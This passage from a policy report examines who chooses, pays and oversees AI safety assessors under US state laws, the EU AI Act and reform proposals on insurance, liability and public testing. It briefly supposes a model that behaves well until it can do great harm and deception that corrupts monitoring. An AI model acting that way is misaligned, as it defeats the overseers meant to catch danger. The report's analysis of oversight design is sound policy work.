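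The state laws do not create such a body. Illinois does not license its auditors, so it cannot revoke a licence, and the Act's penalties apply to developers. Connecticut must run its pilot "within available appropriations", so the Act provides no new money for it. In California, the agency may investigate a registered auditor after receiving a complaint and may remove it from the register. From 2029, removal would be a real punishment, because the auditor would lose the right to do this work. But the auditor's report goes only to the client, which is unlikely to complain that an audit was too lenient. Complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation.

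Officials would also have trouble proving that an IVO was lenient. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design AI tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Two competent IVOs could examine the same model and disagree, and an IVO facing the loss of its licence would claim that its case was just such a disagreement. In *Regulatory Markets*, the government avoids this problem by looking at results, but catastrophic risks produce hardly any results to look at until it is too late to prevent the harm.

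Under Connecticut's law, the state can withdraw approval from an independent verification organization (IVO) if a model it approved causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent and the harm reflects a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. This could work well for privacy breaches, which are frequent enough to reveal a pattern. For an engineered pandemic, the state could withdraw approval on this ground only after the pandemic had begun.

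Regulators also find it hard to threaten revocation when there are few replacements. After Andersen's collapse, companies had four global accounting firms instead of five, and regulators had good reason to avoid losing another. AI assessors are much scarcer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to retain an IVO starting one year after the government licensed the first one with capacity to take a client. If there were only one IVO, developers could not shop around, but revoking its license would stop the assessments.

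The threat of lawsuits could add to the pressure on IVOs, since a victim doesn't need to worry about keeping the market supplied. IAPP's *A view from DC* reported that a June 2026 draft of the federal bill would have removed that threat by giving the IVOs themselves a liability shield. The sponsors' summary of the bill they introduced in July does not mention one.

### Paying IVOs to find faults

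A government could also use money to make IVOs vigilant. Paying them a bounty for each dangerous model they catch can fail badly, according to *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023). The paper models a regulatory market in which companies and private regulators gradually copy the most successful strategies. Companies learn to behave well when their regulator is thorough and to cut corners when it is lax. A thorough regulator then finds nothing wrong and earns no bounties, even though its thoroughness stops its clients from cutting corners.

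One recommendation is to pay independent verification organizations (IVOs) by default and withhold the money from any that missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. In a hypothetical example, thorough testing costs an IVO an extra $1 million, and the government's reward is $5 million. A thorough IVO's client behaves safely, while a lax IVO's client cuts corners and is caught by the IVO 10% of the time.

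| | Thorough IVO | Lax IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each danger caught | loses $1 million | earns $0.5 million |
| Reward unless a check exposes a missed danger; checks expose half of them | earns $4 million | earns $2.75 million |
| The same reward, but checks expose one missed danger in ten | earns $4 million | earns $4.55 million |

With the bounty, a lax IVO does better than a thorough one. With the recommended reward, the thorough IVO does better, but only if back-checks expose more than about 22% of the dangers that lax IVOs miss. Back-checks are therefore still needed, and the reward makes them more powerful because an IVO that misses a danger has more to lose.

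The 2026 state laws include neither a public reward for accurate audits nor routine back-checks. Their rules against fees that depend on the result would not necessarily prevent such a reward. The Illinois rule applies to payments by the developer, so the state could still pay auditors for accuracy, as the economists did in Gujarat. California's rule forbids IVOs to accept any terms that tie payment to the result of an assessment. That would probably rule out a bounty for finding faults, but might allow a bonus for being right, whether the model passed or failed. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the AI industry, but their reports would cover the market as a whole. Someone would still have to retest a model to find out whether a particular IVO had missed something.

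## Self-assessment and outside assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union has used officially approved private certifiers for decades, for products from lifts to breast implants, while none of the American schemes for licensing AI verifiers is running yet. The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends its certification system to AI, but most companies will still assess their own systems. The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

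### Two routes to approval

Some of the Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these systems do sensitive tasks listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, deciding on public benefits or identifying people by their faces. Others are safety components of products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, use suitable data, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Before selling the system, the provider must show that it has met these requirements.

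For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider checks its own system. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a copy of the rules on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, sets out the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, checks its technical documentation against the rules, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules.

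A hiring program that needs an independent audit in New York City will therefore need only its maker's approval in Europe. The European assessment covers far more than New York's impact ratios, but nobody outside the company has to confirm the result. A provider can also decide that its program is not high-risk at all, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider must then document its reasons and register the program, so officials have a record they can question, which New York's officials often lack.

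The EU limited outside assessment partly because product certifiers had little experience with AI. The Commission can extend it to the other seven areas if self-assessment proves inadequate and there are enough certifiers.

The exception is biometrics, which includes face recognition and software intended to read emotions. A provider that has not fully applied an official technical standard must have its system assessed by a notified body, a certifier that a national authority has approved. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider "may choose any of the notified bodies", but a public authority assesses systems meant for police, immigration or asylum services. The provider normally pays the fee.

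The notified body examines the provider's quality system and documents. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. But under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body gets access to the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable methods have failed. The provider must also declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which prevents the simplest kind of assessor shopping. Notified bodies must tell one another about refusals, but a provider can still start with the one that has the most lenient reputation.

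*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the Act so that some providers no longer choose their assessor, as in the Gujarat trial. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission will appoint the notified body, and the company will pay that body directly. The Commission can also withdraw the work at once from a notified body that does it badly. The amendment will affect few systems because few need a notified body.

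### Who writes the standards

An engineer can't tell what to build from phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy". The Commission therefore asks European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write detailed technical standards. These are private associations whose committees draw heavily on experts from industry. A standard becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets a harmonised standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning officials must assume the system satisfies the parts of the law the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

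Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards committees. Critics see this as a second delegation, because the legislature lets private committees decide what the law requires and then lets each provider decide whether it has complied. The committees' choices can be political as well as technical. A committee might have to decide, for example, how many honest people a fraud detector may wrongly accuse, or whether its error rate may be higher for immigrants.

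Standards bodies might avoid that decision by requiring providers only to measure and record their error rates. A provider could then meet the standard with a very inaccurate system, much as chemical companies could earn certification without cutting pollution. In biometrics, a provider that applies the standard in full may also assess its own system instead of using a notified body.

The committees missed their August 2025 deadline. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that providers are meanwhile writing their own definitions, which courts may later treat as the meaning of the law. It cites the Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud. No published standard set an acceptable error rate, so nothing outside the agency forced it to stop.

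Courts could still reject the providers' definitions, as the article acknowledges. Public standards also have an advantage over the private technologies of compliance that Bamberger criticised, because outsiders can read and dispute them. But the people most likely to spend years on standards committees work for companies that the standards will bind.

### What applies in December 2026

The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce them.

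| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned uses of AI | In force since February 2025. A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025 and Commission enforcement in August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | In force since August 2026, and since 2 December for systems already on sale by then |
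| High-risk uses in Annex III | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

National authorities also gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) points out that enforcement can start only where a country has set up its authority.

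The delay can have effects long after it ends, because systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same program for years without any conformity assessment. This gives providers a reason to release products early and then avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make the products safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

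### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The best-known failure of a notified body involved breast implants. In March 2010, French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling its implants with a cheap silicone not approved for medical use. Roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. The company soon went into liquidation, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified PIP's quality system since 1997.

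TÜV had checked PIP's quality system and design documents. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence from TÜV.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. In February 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records. But they had to take all necessary steps if they saw evidence that a device might not comply. The court left it to national law to decide whether a notified body that failed in its duties owed patients damages.

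National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that notified bodies can in principle be liable for patients' injuries, and sent the case back to a lower court. French courts ruled both for and against TÜV before the Paris Court of Appeal found it negligent in 2021. TÜV maintained that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it too.

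PIP's conduct is a clear case of moral hazard, since it saved money on silicone while patients bore the harm. TÜV's part is harder to judge. PIP paid TÜV's fees, which gave TÜV a reason to be lenient, but the rules also required little, and a publicly paid assessor could have made the same eight announced visits. As with New York's bias audits, a narrowly defined task can explain much of the failure even if the assessor was honest.

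### What changed, and what the AI Act copied

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which took full effect in 2021, expanded the duties of notified bodies. They must now audit manufacturers of higher-risk devices at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. During the unannounced visit, they test samples or check the manufacturer's own tests. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Teams from the Commission and several countries also assess the notified bodies. PIP's fraud lasted for most of a decade, so even one surprise visit every five years would have had a good chance of exposing it.

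Tighter supervision also left too few notified bodies to recertify existing devices in time, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to 2027 and 2028 to avoid device shortages. AI certifiers could face a similar backlog.

Like the medical device rules, the AI Act sets detailed requirements for notified bodies' independence and competence, gives them access to the provider's premises, and lets them run further tests after certification. But Annex VII requires only "periodic" audits, with no set frequency and no mention of surprise visits. A provider could therefore prepare for an audit much as PIP did, and could swap in a different version of its software far more easily than PIP could hide drums of silicone. The Act does require providers to report changes that could affect compliance.

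AI in medical devices will get more scrutiny, because its makers must meet the AI Act's requirements and also follow the medical device procedure, which includes surprise visits from the notified body. A face-recognition company will not get surprise visits from its notified body, though public authorities may inspect it unannounced.

### Why certification works for lifts

Defenders of the European system can point to its everyday record. Since 1985 the EU has set broad safety requirements in law for products such as toys, lifts and gas appliances, and left the details to standards. Many manufacturers certify their own goods, and notified bodies check the more dangerous types. Hundreds of millions of people use these products, and most never come to harm. National authorities issued more than 4,000 alerts about dangerous products in 2024, which shows that some unsafe products reach the market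 but also that authorities check for them.

This record depends on conditions that many AI systems don't meet. An inspector can load a lift beyond its limit and see whether the brakes hold, and the lift will behave much the same next year. If it falls, the failure is obvious, investigators can trace the cause, and the manufacturer may have to pay. The building's owner also wants a safe lift. Engineers wrote the standards after learning from decades of accidents.

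Software that looks for tumours on scans comes fairly close to this, since biopsies later show whether it was right. Hiring software does not, because a rejected applicant seldom learns that the program made a mistake, and the employer who bought it may not care. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers software, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It will make providers pay for more of the harm they cause, but only for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, which do not include an unfair rejection.

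### Outside evaluators for the most capable models

Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and requires the provider of such a model to test it and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. The Commission has judged the Code an adequate way to comply, but the Code does not create a presumption of conformity.

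The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) says that qualified, independent external evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, will test each model. The first of two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has been through the full process or was on the market before July 2025. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and have no known feature that materially increases the risk. This exception is sensible for small models and should rarely excuse a developer's most capable one. But the developer runs the benchmarks, and a half-hearted effort could make a new model look weaker than it is.

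The second exception applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it does not have to postpone the release. With so few assessors available, some searches will fail despite a sincere effort, but a developer could also make failure more likely by offering unattractive terms. An earlier draft of the Code, quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, suggested the Commission's AI Office as a possible tester before release, but the final clause leaves this out.

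The developer still chooses the evaluator, though it must explain the choice to the AI Office. The Code offers evaluators better terms than METR has sometimes had. They should get enough time (at least 20 business days for most tests) and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. After release, developers must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access and may not retaliate against those who follow certain rules. Developers can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days, whereas METR needed OpenAI's approval for its whole report on GPT-5.

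Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each model, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The report must include at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant test. Suppose one test run in ten went wrong because the tester stopped the model too early. Five samples would have a 41% chance of including at least one of these runs, and 44 samples would have a 99% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so it could back-check the tests without running the model itself.

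### The AI Office and its scientific panel

Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the example at the start of the report, with a 10% chance of detection, the fine had to exceed $1.5 billion for honesty to be more profitable than dishonesty. A 3% fine exceeds that amount for a developer with annual revenue above $50 billion, so the EU's penalties could deter the largest developers, unlike California's $1 million fines.

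The AI Office also gets help from experts whom developers neither choose nor pay. In June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They must not have conflicts of interest with AI providers and must publish a declaration of interests. They can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert allows the Commission to use its powers to request documents, evaluate the model or demand changes, though the Commission does not have to act.

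The panel also can't demand documents from a developer. A third of its members must first back a request to the Commission, and the AI Office can refuse it. The experts may therefore have trouble spotting a danger that a developer has left out of its public reports. They could act as back-checkers by helping the AI Office evaluate a model, but only if the office decides to open an evaluation.

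## Proposals to change who chooses, pays and answers for the tester

In early December 2026, the six companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so they will choose their auditors before settling what the auditors are to check. Reformers propose taking some of these choices away from developers, or making someone pay when an assessment is wrong.

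### Rules on independence

The mildest reforms let the developer keep choosing and paying its assessor but restrict the ties between them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that no assessor depend on one client for a large share of its revenue or sell consulting to the companies it audits. People who move between a developer and an assessor would have to wait out a cooling-off period, and a public register would list assessors' financial interests. Standard contracts would guarantee every assessor the same access, so a developer couldn't pick the one that asked to see the least. If a developer withheld information without a good reason, the assessor would count that against the developer.

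Some of these rules already appear in AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, Transluce and five other organisations founded in December 2025. Under AEF-1, evaluators' pay must not depend on their findings, and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. They also decide how to test, rather than just confirming the developer's approach. But AEF-1 is self-regulation by evaluators, and a developer that dislikes its terms can look for an evaluator that doesn't insist on them.

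Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to include a statement of how far readers can rely on it. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with stricter independence rules at each higher level. Their cost figures are very rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditors do | Cost | What they could still miss | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system for a few weeks or months, largely taking the company's word for the rest | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Auditors disclose conflicts |
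| AAL-2 | Spend months interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's own tests | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Cooling-off periods, several sources of revenue, disclosed terms |
| AAL-3 | Monitor the company for years, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Someone other than the developer pays |
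| AAL-4 | Check continuously for deliberate deception, including surprise inspections of hardware | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement |

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 if investment began soon. The rule that someone other than the developer must pay the auditor starts at AAL-3, which may not exist yet. They wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but did not recommend one because there was so little evidence.

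The evidence for independence rules comes mostly from accounting, where research has found that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings. New York City bars auditors of hiring software from having a financial interest in the client, but some clients still paid for audits and then hid the results.

### Too few people without a conflict

A specialist firm may be unable to meet a limit on financial dependence. In other professions, a client often counts as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15% of a firm's fees. An assessor that worked only for frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would need seven clients to stay below 15% and ten to keep each at 10%. Only six companies, including a chipmaker, signed the accord. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that assessors could also take clients outside frontier AI. A large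 accounting firm would meet the limit easily, so a strict one could shift work to firms that know less about AI.

Rules against owning shares cause a similar problem. Many frontier AI experts hold shares in AI companies, and those who used to work for a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly. But if a harsh report would lower a developer's value by 5%, an assessor with $2 million of its shares would lose $100,000 by writing one. An assessor with shares in a rival might gain from the same report.

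Excluding everyone who owns shares in the company or recently worked there could leave too few auditors who understand the systems. Brundage and colleagues would therefore bar only lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and let others on the team take part if they disclosed their holdings. A recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question. They acknowledge that a lead auditor with no shares might then act as a front for a subcontractor with many. The compromise seems reasonable while experts are scarce, since an auditor with no conflicts but little expertise may miss more than a conflicted expert would hide. However, readers must be able to see who did which part of the work.

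Critics also object to non-financial ties. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Refusing developers' money will not reassure people who think an evaluator exaggerates danger. A register of shareholdings would not settle this dispute either, but publishing the evidence behind each finding would at least let critics on both sides check it.

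### Taking the choice away from the developer

The Gujarat trial suggests going further, since auditors there became far more honest once factories could no longer choose or pay them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Congress would create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditing firms, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. An auditor that upset a developer would still get its next job from the clearinghouse.

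But Gujarat's reform also relied on back-checks. Its auditors all did much the same job, whereas AI assessors specialise. Apollo Research, for example, concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. If only two firms could test for a particular danger, choosing between them by lot would mean that neither had to please the developer, but it would do little to remove a lenient one. Developers might also object to an assigned auditor that had just seen a rival's secrets.

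The opt-in fee is a more serious weakness, because a developer that expected a bad report could stay out. A compulsory fee would solve this at little cost to developers. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, the threshold for the audits that Illinois will require.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes another way to pool the money, an AI Assessment Fund that developers would pay into. Assessors paid from a fund have less reason to worry about displeasing the developer they assess. But if developers could still choose which assessor received the money, lenient assessors would get more work, just as they would if developers paid them directly.

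### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

An assessor paid from a common fund has little reason to be lenient, but it also loses little if it is careless. Weil, who expects licensed verifiers to compete on leniency, would instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would pay for harm the developer caused, up to a limit. It would assess the developer, or hire specialists to do so, and could make further cover conditional on fixing the problems found. It would lose money on claims if it charged too little for the risk, and lose the customer if it charged too much. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay claims, which requires much less knowledge of AI than supervising verifiers does.

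In the example at the start of the report, a developer could gain $200 million by releasing a model with a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and could pay at most $5 billion of the damage. Suppose the law required $20 billion of cover. An insurer that knew about the flaw would add at least $200 million to the premium, since it would have a 1% chance of paying out $20 billion, and that would cancel the developer's gain. The developer would still want to hide the flaw, but an insurer that didn't know about it would be taking on $200 million of expected losses without charging for them, so it would have good reason to pay $1 million for an AAL-2 audit.

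Insurers have paid for honest testing before. Fire insurers backed the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, founded in 1894, because they paid for fire damage and needed to know which electrical products were dangerous. It became Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers now pay, and Weil argues that it earned its authority while answering to the insurers. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose ratings include how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. The pedestrian ratings are a closer parallel to AI, because pedestrians have no say in which car a driver buys.

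But fires and car crashes are common, so insurers soon find out if a test is misleading. The Institute can also buy a car from a dealer and crash it, whereas an assessor needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had a record of losses, and that they charge more when they are unsure. A developer that was hard to assess would pay a higher premium, giving it a reason to let assessors in. He proposes that insurers reassess a developer after a major change, such as training a new frontier model or releasing a model's files to the public.

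### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can also make people careless. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers prevent more harm than their cover encourages. Insurers have written safety codes, inspected customers and paid for safety research. They have also underpriced their cover to win business, and encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information that might expose them to lawsuits.

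Trout answers that insurance can make companies more careful only if something other than insurance is already making them careless and the insurer can correct it. Whether the insurer can do so depends on the risk, the customer and the insurance market. Trout finds several causes of carelessness in frontier AI. Developers are racing for customers, their founders tend to be overconfident, and a company that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals. An accident would also damage the whole industry's reputation.

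The design of the policy affects how much reason the same developer has to prevent accidents. Without insurance, it would have to pay for a $3 billion accident itself. With a policy that covered the first $20 billion of damage, it would pay nothing beyond any deductible, so it would have less reason to prevent such an accident. With a policy that covered only damage between $5 billion and $25 billion, it would still pay for the whole $3 billion accident and have just as much reason to prevent it, while the insurer would pay for the losses the developer could not.

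Trout recommends a mandate limited to catastrophic risks for similar reasons. Customers and lawsuits already give companies some reason to prevent smaller accidents, especially those that hurt buyers of the product. Trout also wants a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the companies it insures. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer it alone owned, since no outsider would then have money at risk.

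This conflicts with Weil, who relies on competition between insurers to keep premiums accurate. Competing insurers may instead charge too little to win customers, as credit rating agencies competed by giving high ratings. A mutual would not have to compete for customers, and each member would have a reason to insist that the others be careful. But the members might all prefer low premiums and lenient inspections, particularly if they thought a disaster was unlikely. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

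The amount of cover available may be the biggest obstacle. American nuclear operators carry about $500 million of private liability insurance per site. If AI developers could buy only that much, the flaw in the example would add about $5 million to the premium, which would not stop a $200 million release. Even $20 billion would cover only a small fraction of some possible losses. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is 800 times as much.

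An insurer also loses no more in a $10 trillion disaster than in one just large enough to bankrupt it. Weil accepts that, for such extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, with public oversight of the dangers that premiums don't reflect. He adds that the precautions that prevent smaller losses, such as better containment and monitoring, would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. This is plausible for break-ins like those of summer 2026, but less so for a model that behaved well until it could do great harm, because the insurer would have no small claims to warn it.

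Weil also wants courts to punish near misses. Suppose a reckless practice has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, for an expected harm of $1 billion. It also has a 20% chance of causing a minor accident that exposes it. To make the developer bear the full expected harm, a court would have to award $5 billion after the minor accident. The developer in the example could barely pay that. But the judge would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened, with no more of a record than the insurer had.

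### Sharing the bill among developers

Another way to find more money is to make developers liable for one another's disasters, as nuclear operators are under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. If an accident costs more than the operator's private insurance covers, the operator of every licensed US reactor must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which makes roughly $16 billion available. Operators owe nothing above the limit, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. No accident has yet triggered the shared payments. Private insurance covered the claims after Three Mile Island.

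Suppose five AI developers could each pay $5 billion, and one of them caused the $100 billion disaster. Under ordinary liability, the victims would recover $5 billion. If the other four also had to pay as much of the rest as they could, the victims would recover $25 billion. A 1% chance of the disaster would then have an expected cost of $50 million for each of the four, so each would have a strong reason to want that developer inspected. This would give AI companies some of the shared fate that made nuclear operators willing to criticise one another.

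The order of payment matters here too. If all five split every bill equally from the first dollar, a developer that caused $5 billion of damage would pay only $1 billion. This would reduce *s*, the part of the harm that a careless company bears. Weil instead proposes "residual" liability, which would cover only what the responsible company could not pay.

Even so, careful developers would pay for careless ones, and one accident could bankrupt the whole industry, whereas nuclear operators can spread the cost over more than 90 reactors. A developer would hesitate to let a rival's inspectors see its research, and American courts might struggle to collect from foreign companies. Weil suggests the government could share the largest losses, as it does under the American terrorism insurance programme, which caps total payments at $100 billion a year. But Trout lists the expectation of government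 help among the things that make companies careless, so a public guarantee would be safer if developers paid for it in advance.

### Liability for assessors

Victims could also sue the assessor. Some legal scholars have proposed strict liability for the auditors and other "gatekeepers" on whom investors rely, who would have to pay for some of their clients' misstatements even if they had been careful. Others would hold them liable only for negligence. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, argues that strict liability does not transfer well to AI, and contrasts rule-bound finance with the unsettled law and standards for AI.

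Suppose an assessor charges $1 million and tests so thoroughly that each model it approves has only a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Under strict liability, its expected liability would be $10 million per assessment, ten times its fee. Careful assessors would leave the market, while a firm with few assets might stay and plan to go bankrupt if a model caused harm.

Some of the finance proposals include a cap, but a cap low enough for assessors to afford would have little effect on rare disasters. If the assessor had to pay no more than ten times its fee, the expected bill would fall to $10,000. Even if lax testing let through models with a 1% chance of disaster, the expected bill would be $100,000, and an assessor would still save money by being lax if thorough testing cost an extra $300,000. Liability for negligence avoids punishing careful assessors, but a court needs to know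 what a careful assessor would have done. After the breast implant scandal, European courts spent years on that question in a field with far more settled rules.

Langenbucher would instead rely on transparency and governance. Assessors would publish their general methods and standards, along with a short certificate or score for each client. They would need accreditation and have to meet independence rules modelled on those for the EU's notified bodies. Each client would also set up something like a board's audit committee, with members able to translate between lawyers and engineers. That could help with Bamberger's worry about what gets lost when programmers turn law into code. The short certificates are less convincing, because readers can learn little from a score about a danger that experts don't yet know how to measure. It may still make sense to hold assessors liable if they lie or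 skip tests they claim to have done, since a court can establish those facts without deciding how safe the model was.

### When the state should do the testing

A public body can test a company's system without taking a fee from the company or having to win its next contract. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems in areas such as aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, where the risk was uncertain and expensive to check, where auditors had to see sensitive information, and where a few companies dominated the market. Private auditors can expand more easily when there are many companies to inspect.

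Frontier AI has most of the features that favour public testing. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the safety tests that matter most, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private assessors, under public supervision, could test models from the outside and audit companies' security and management. Brundage and colleagues would give private assessors a larger role.

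The comparison describes how industries divide the work but does not measure which divisions keep people safe. It classes civil aviation as having heavy public involvement, but Boeing's own employees did much of the certification of the 737 MAX, so a public body can have the final say and still depend on the company's findings.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public tester in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff to do the work itself. The UK's AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That whole sum would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits.

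The two institutes rely mostly on developers to give them access voluntarily, so they have some of the same reasons as METR to avoid offending developers. Legislators could fix this by giving the institutes a right to test, as the EU has done for the AI Office.

Protecting a public tester from politics may be harder. CAISSI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. By August Congress was asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report from October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November ABC News cited two former officials who said that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

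Critics of moving CAISSI closer to the president fear that the White House could alter or play down findings that might hurt the industry. Others think the move could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Both could happen. A government that wants its own companies to win the AI race has a reason to understate their risks, much as a developer does, and the move doesn't weaken that incentive. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more funding and support.

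The proposed clearinghouse would face the same danger, since it would also be a federal body. Siegel Singh is among those who want nonpartisan experts in charge of AI safety, and her paper with Garcia warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder to keep federal agencies independent. They hope that a federal body overseeing private auditors could do useful work even so. But a president who could pressure CAISSI could also pressure the people who accredit and assign the auditors.

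Testing by several countries would make it harder for one government to suppress a result. The public institutes already have a network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the EU and the United States. In July 2026 it issued guidance for private evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. Members have also tested AI systems together. Brundage and colleagues list nine that joined a project on AI agents in July 2025. The only member missing was the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.
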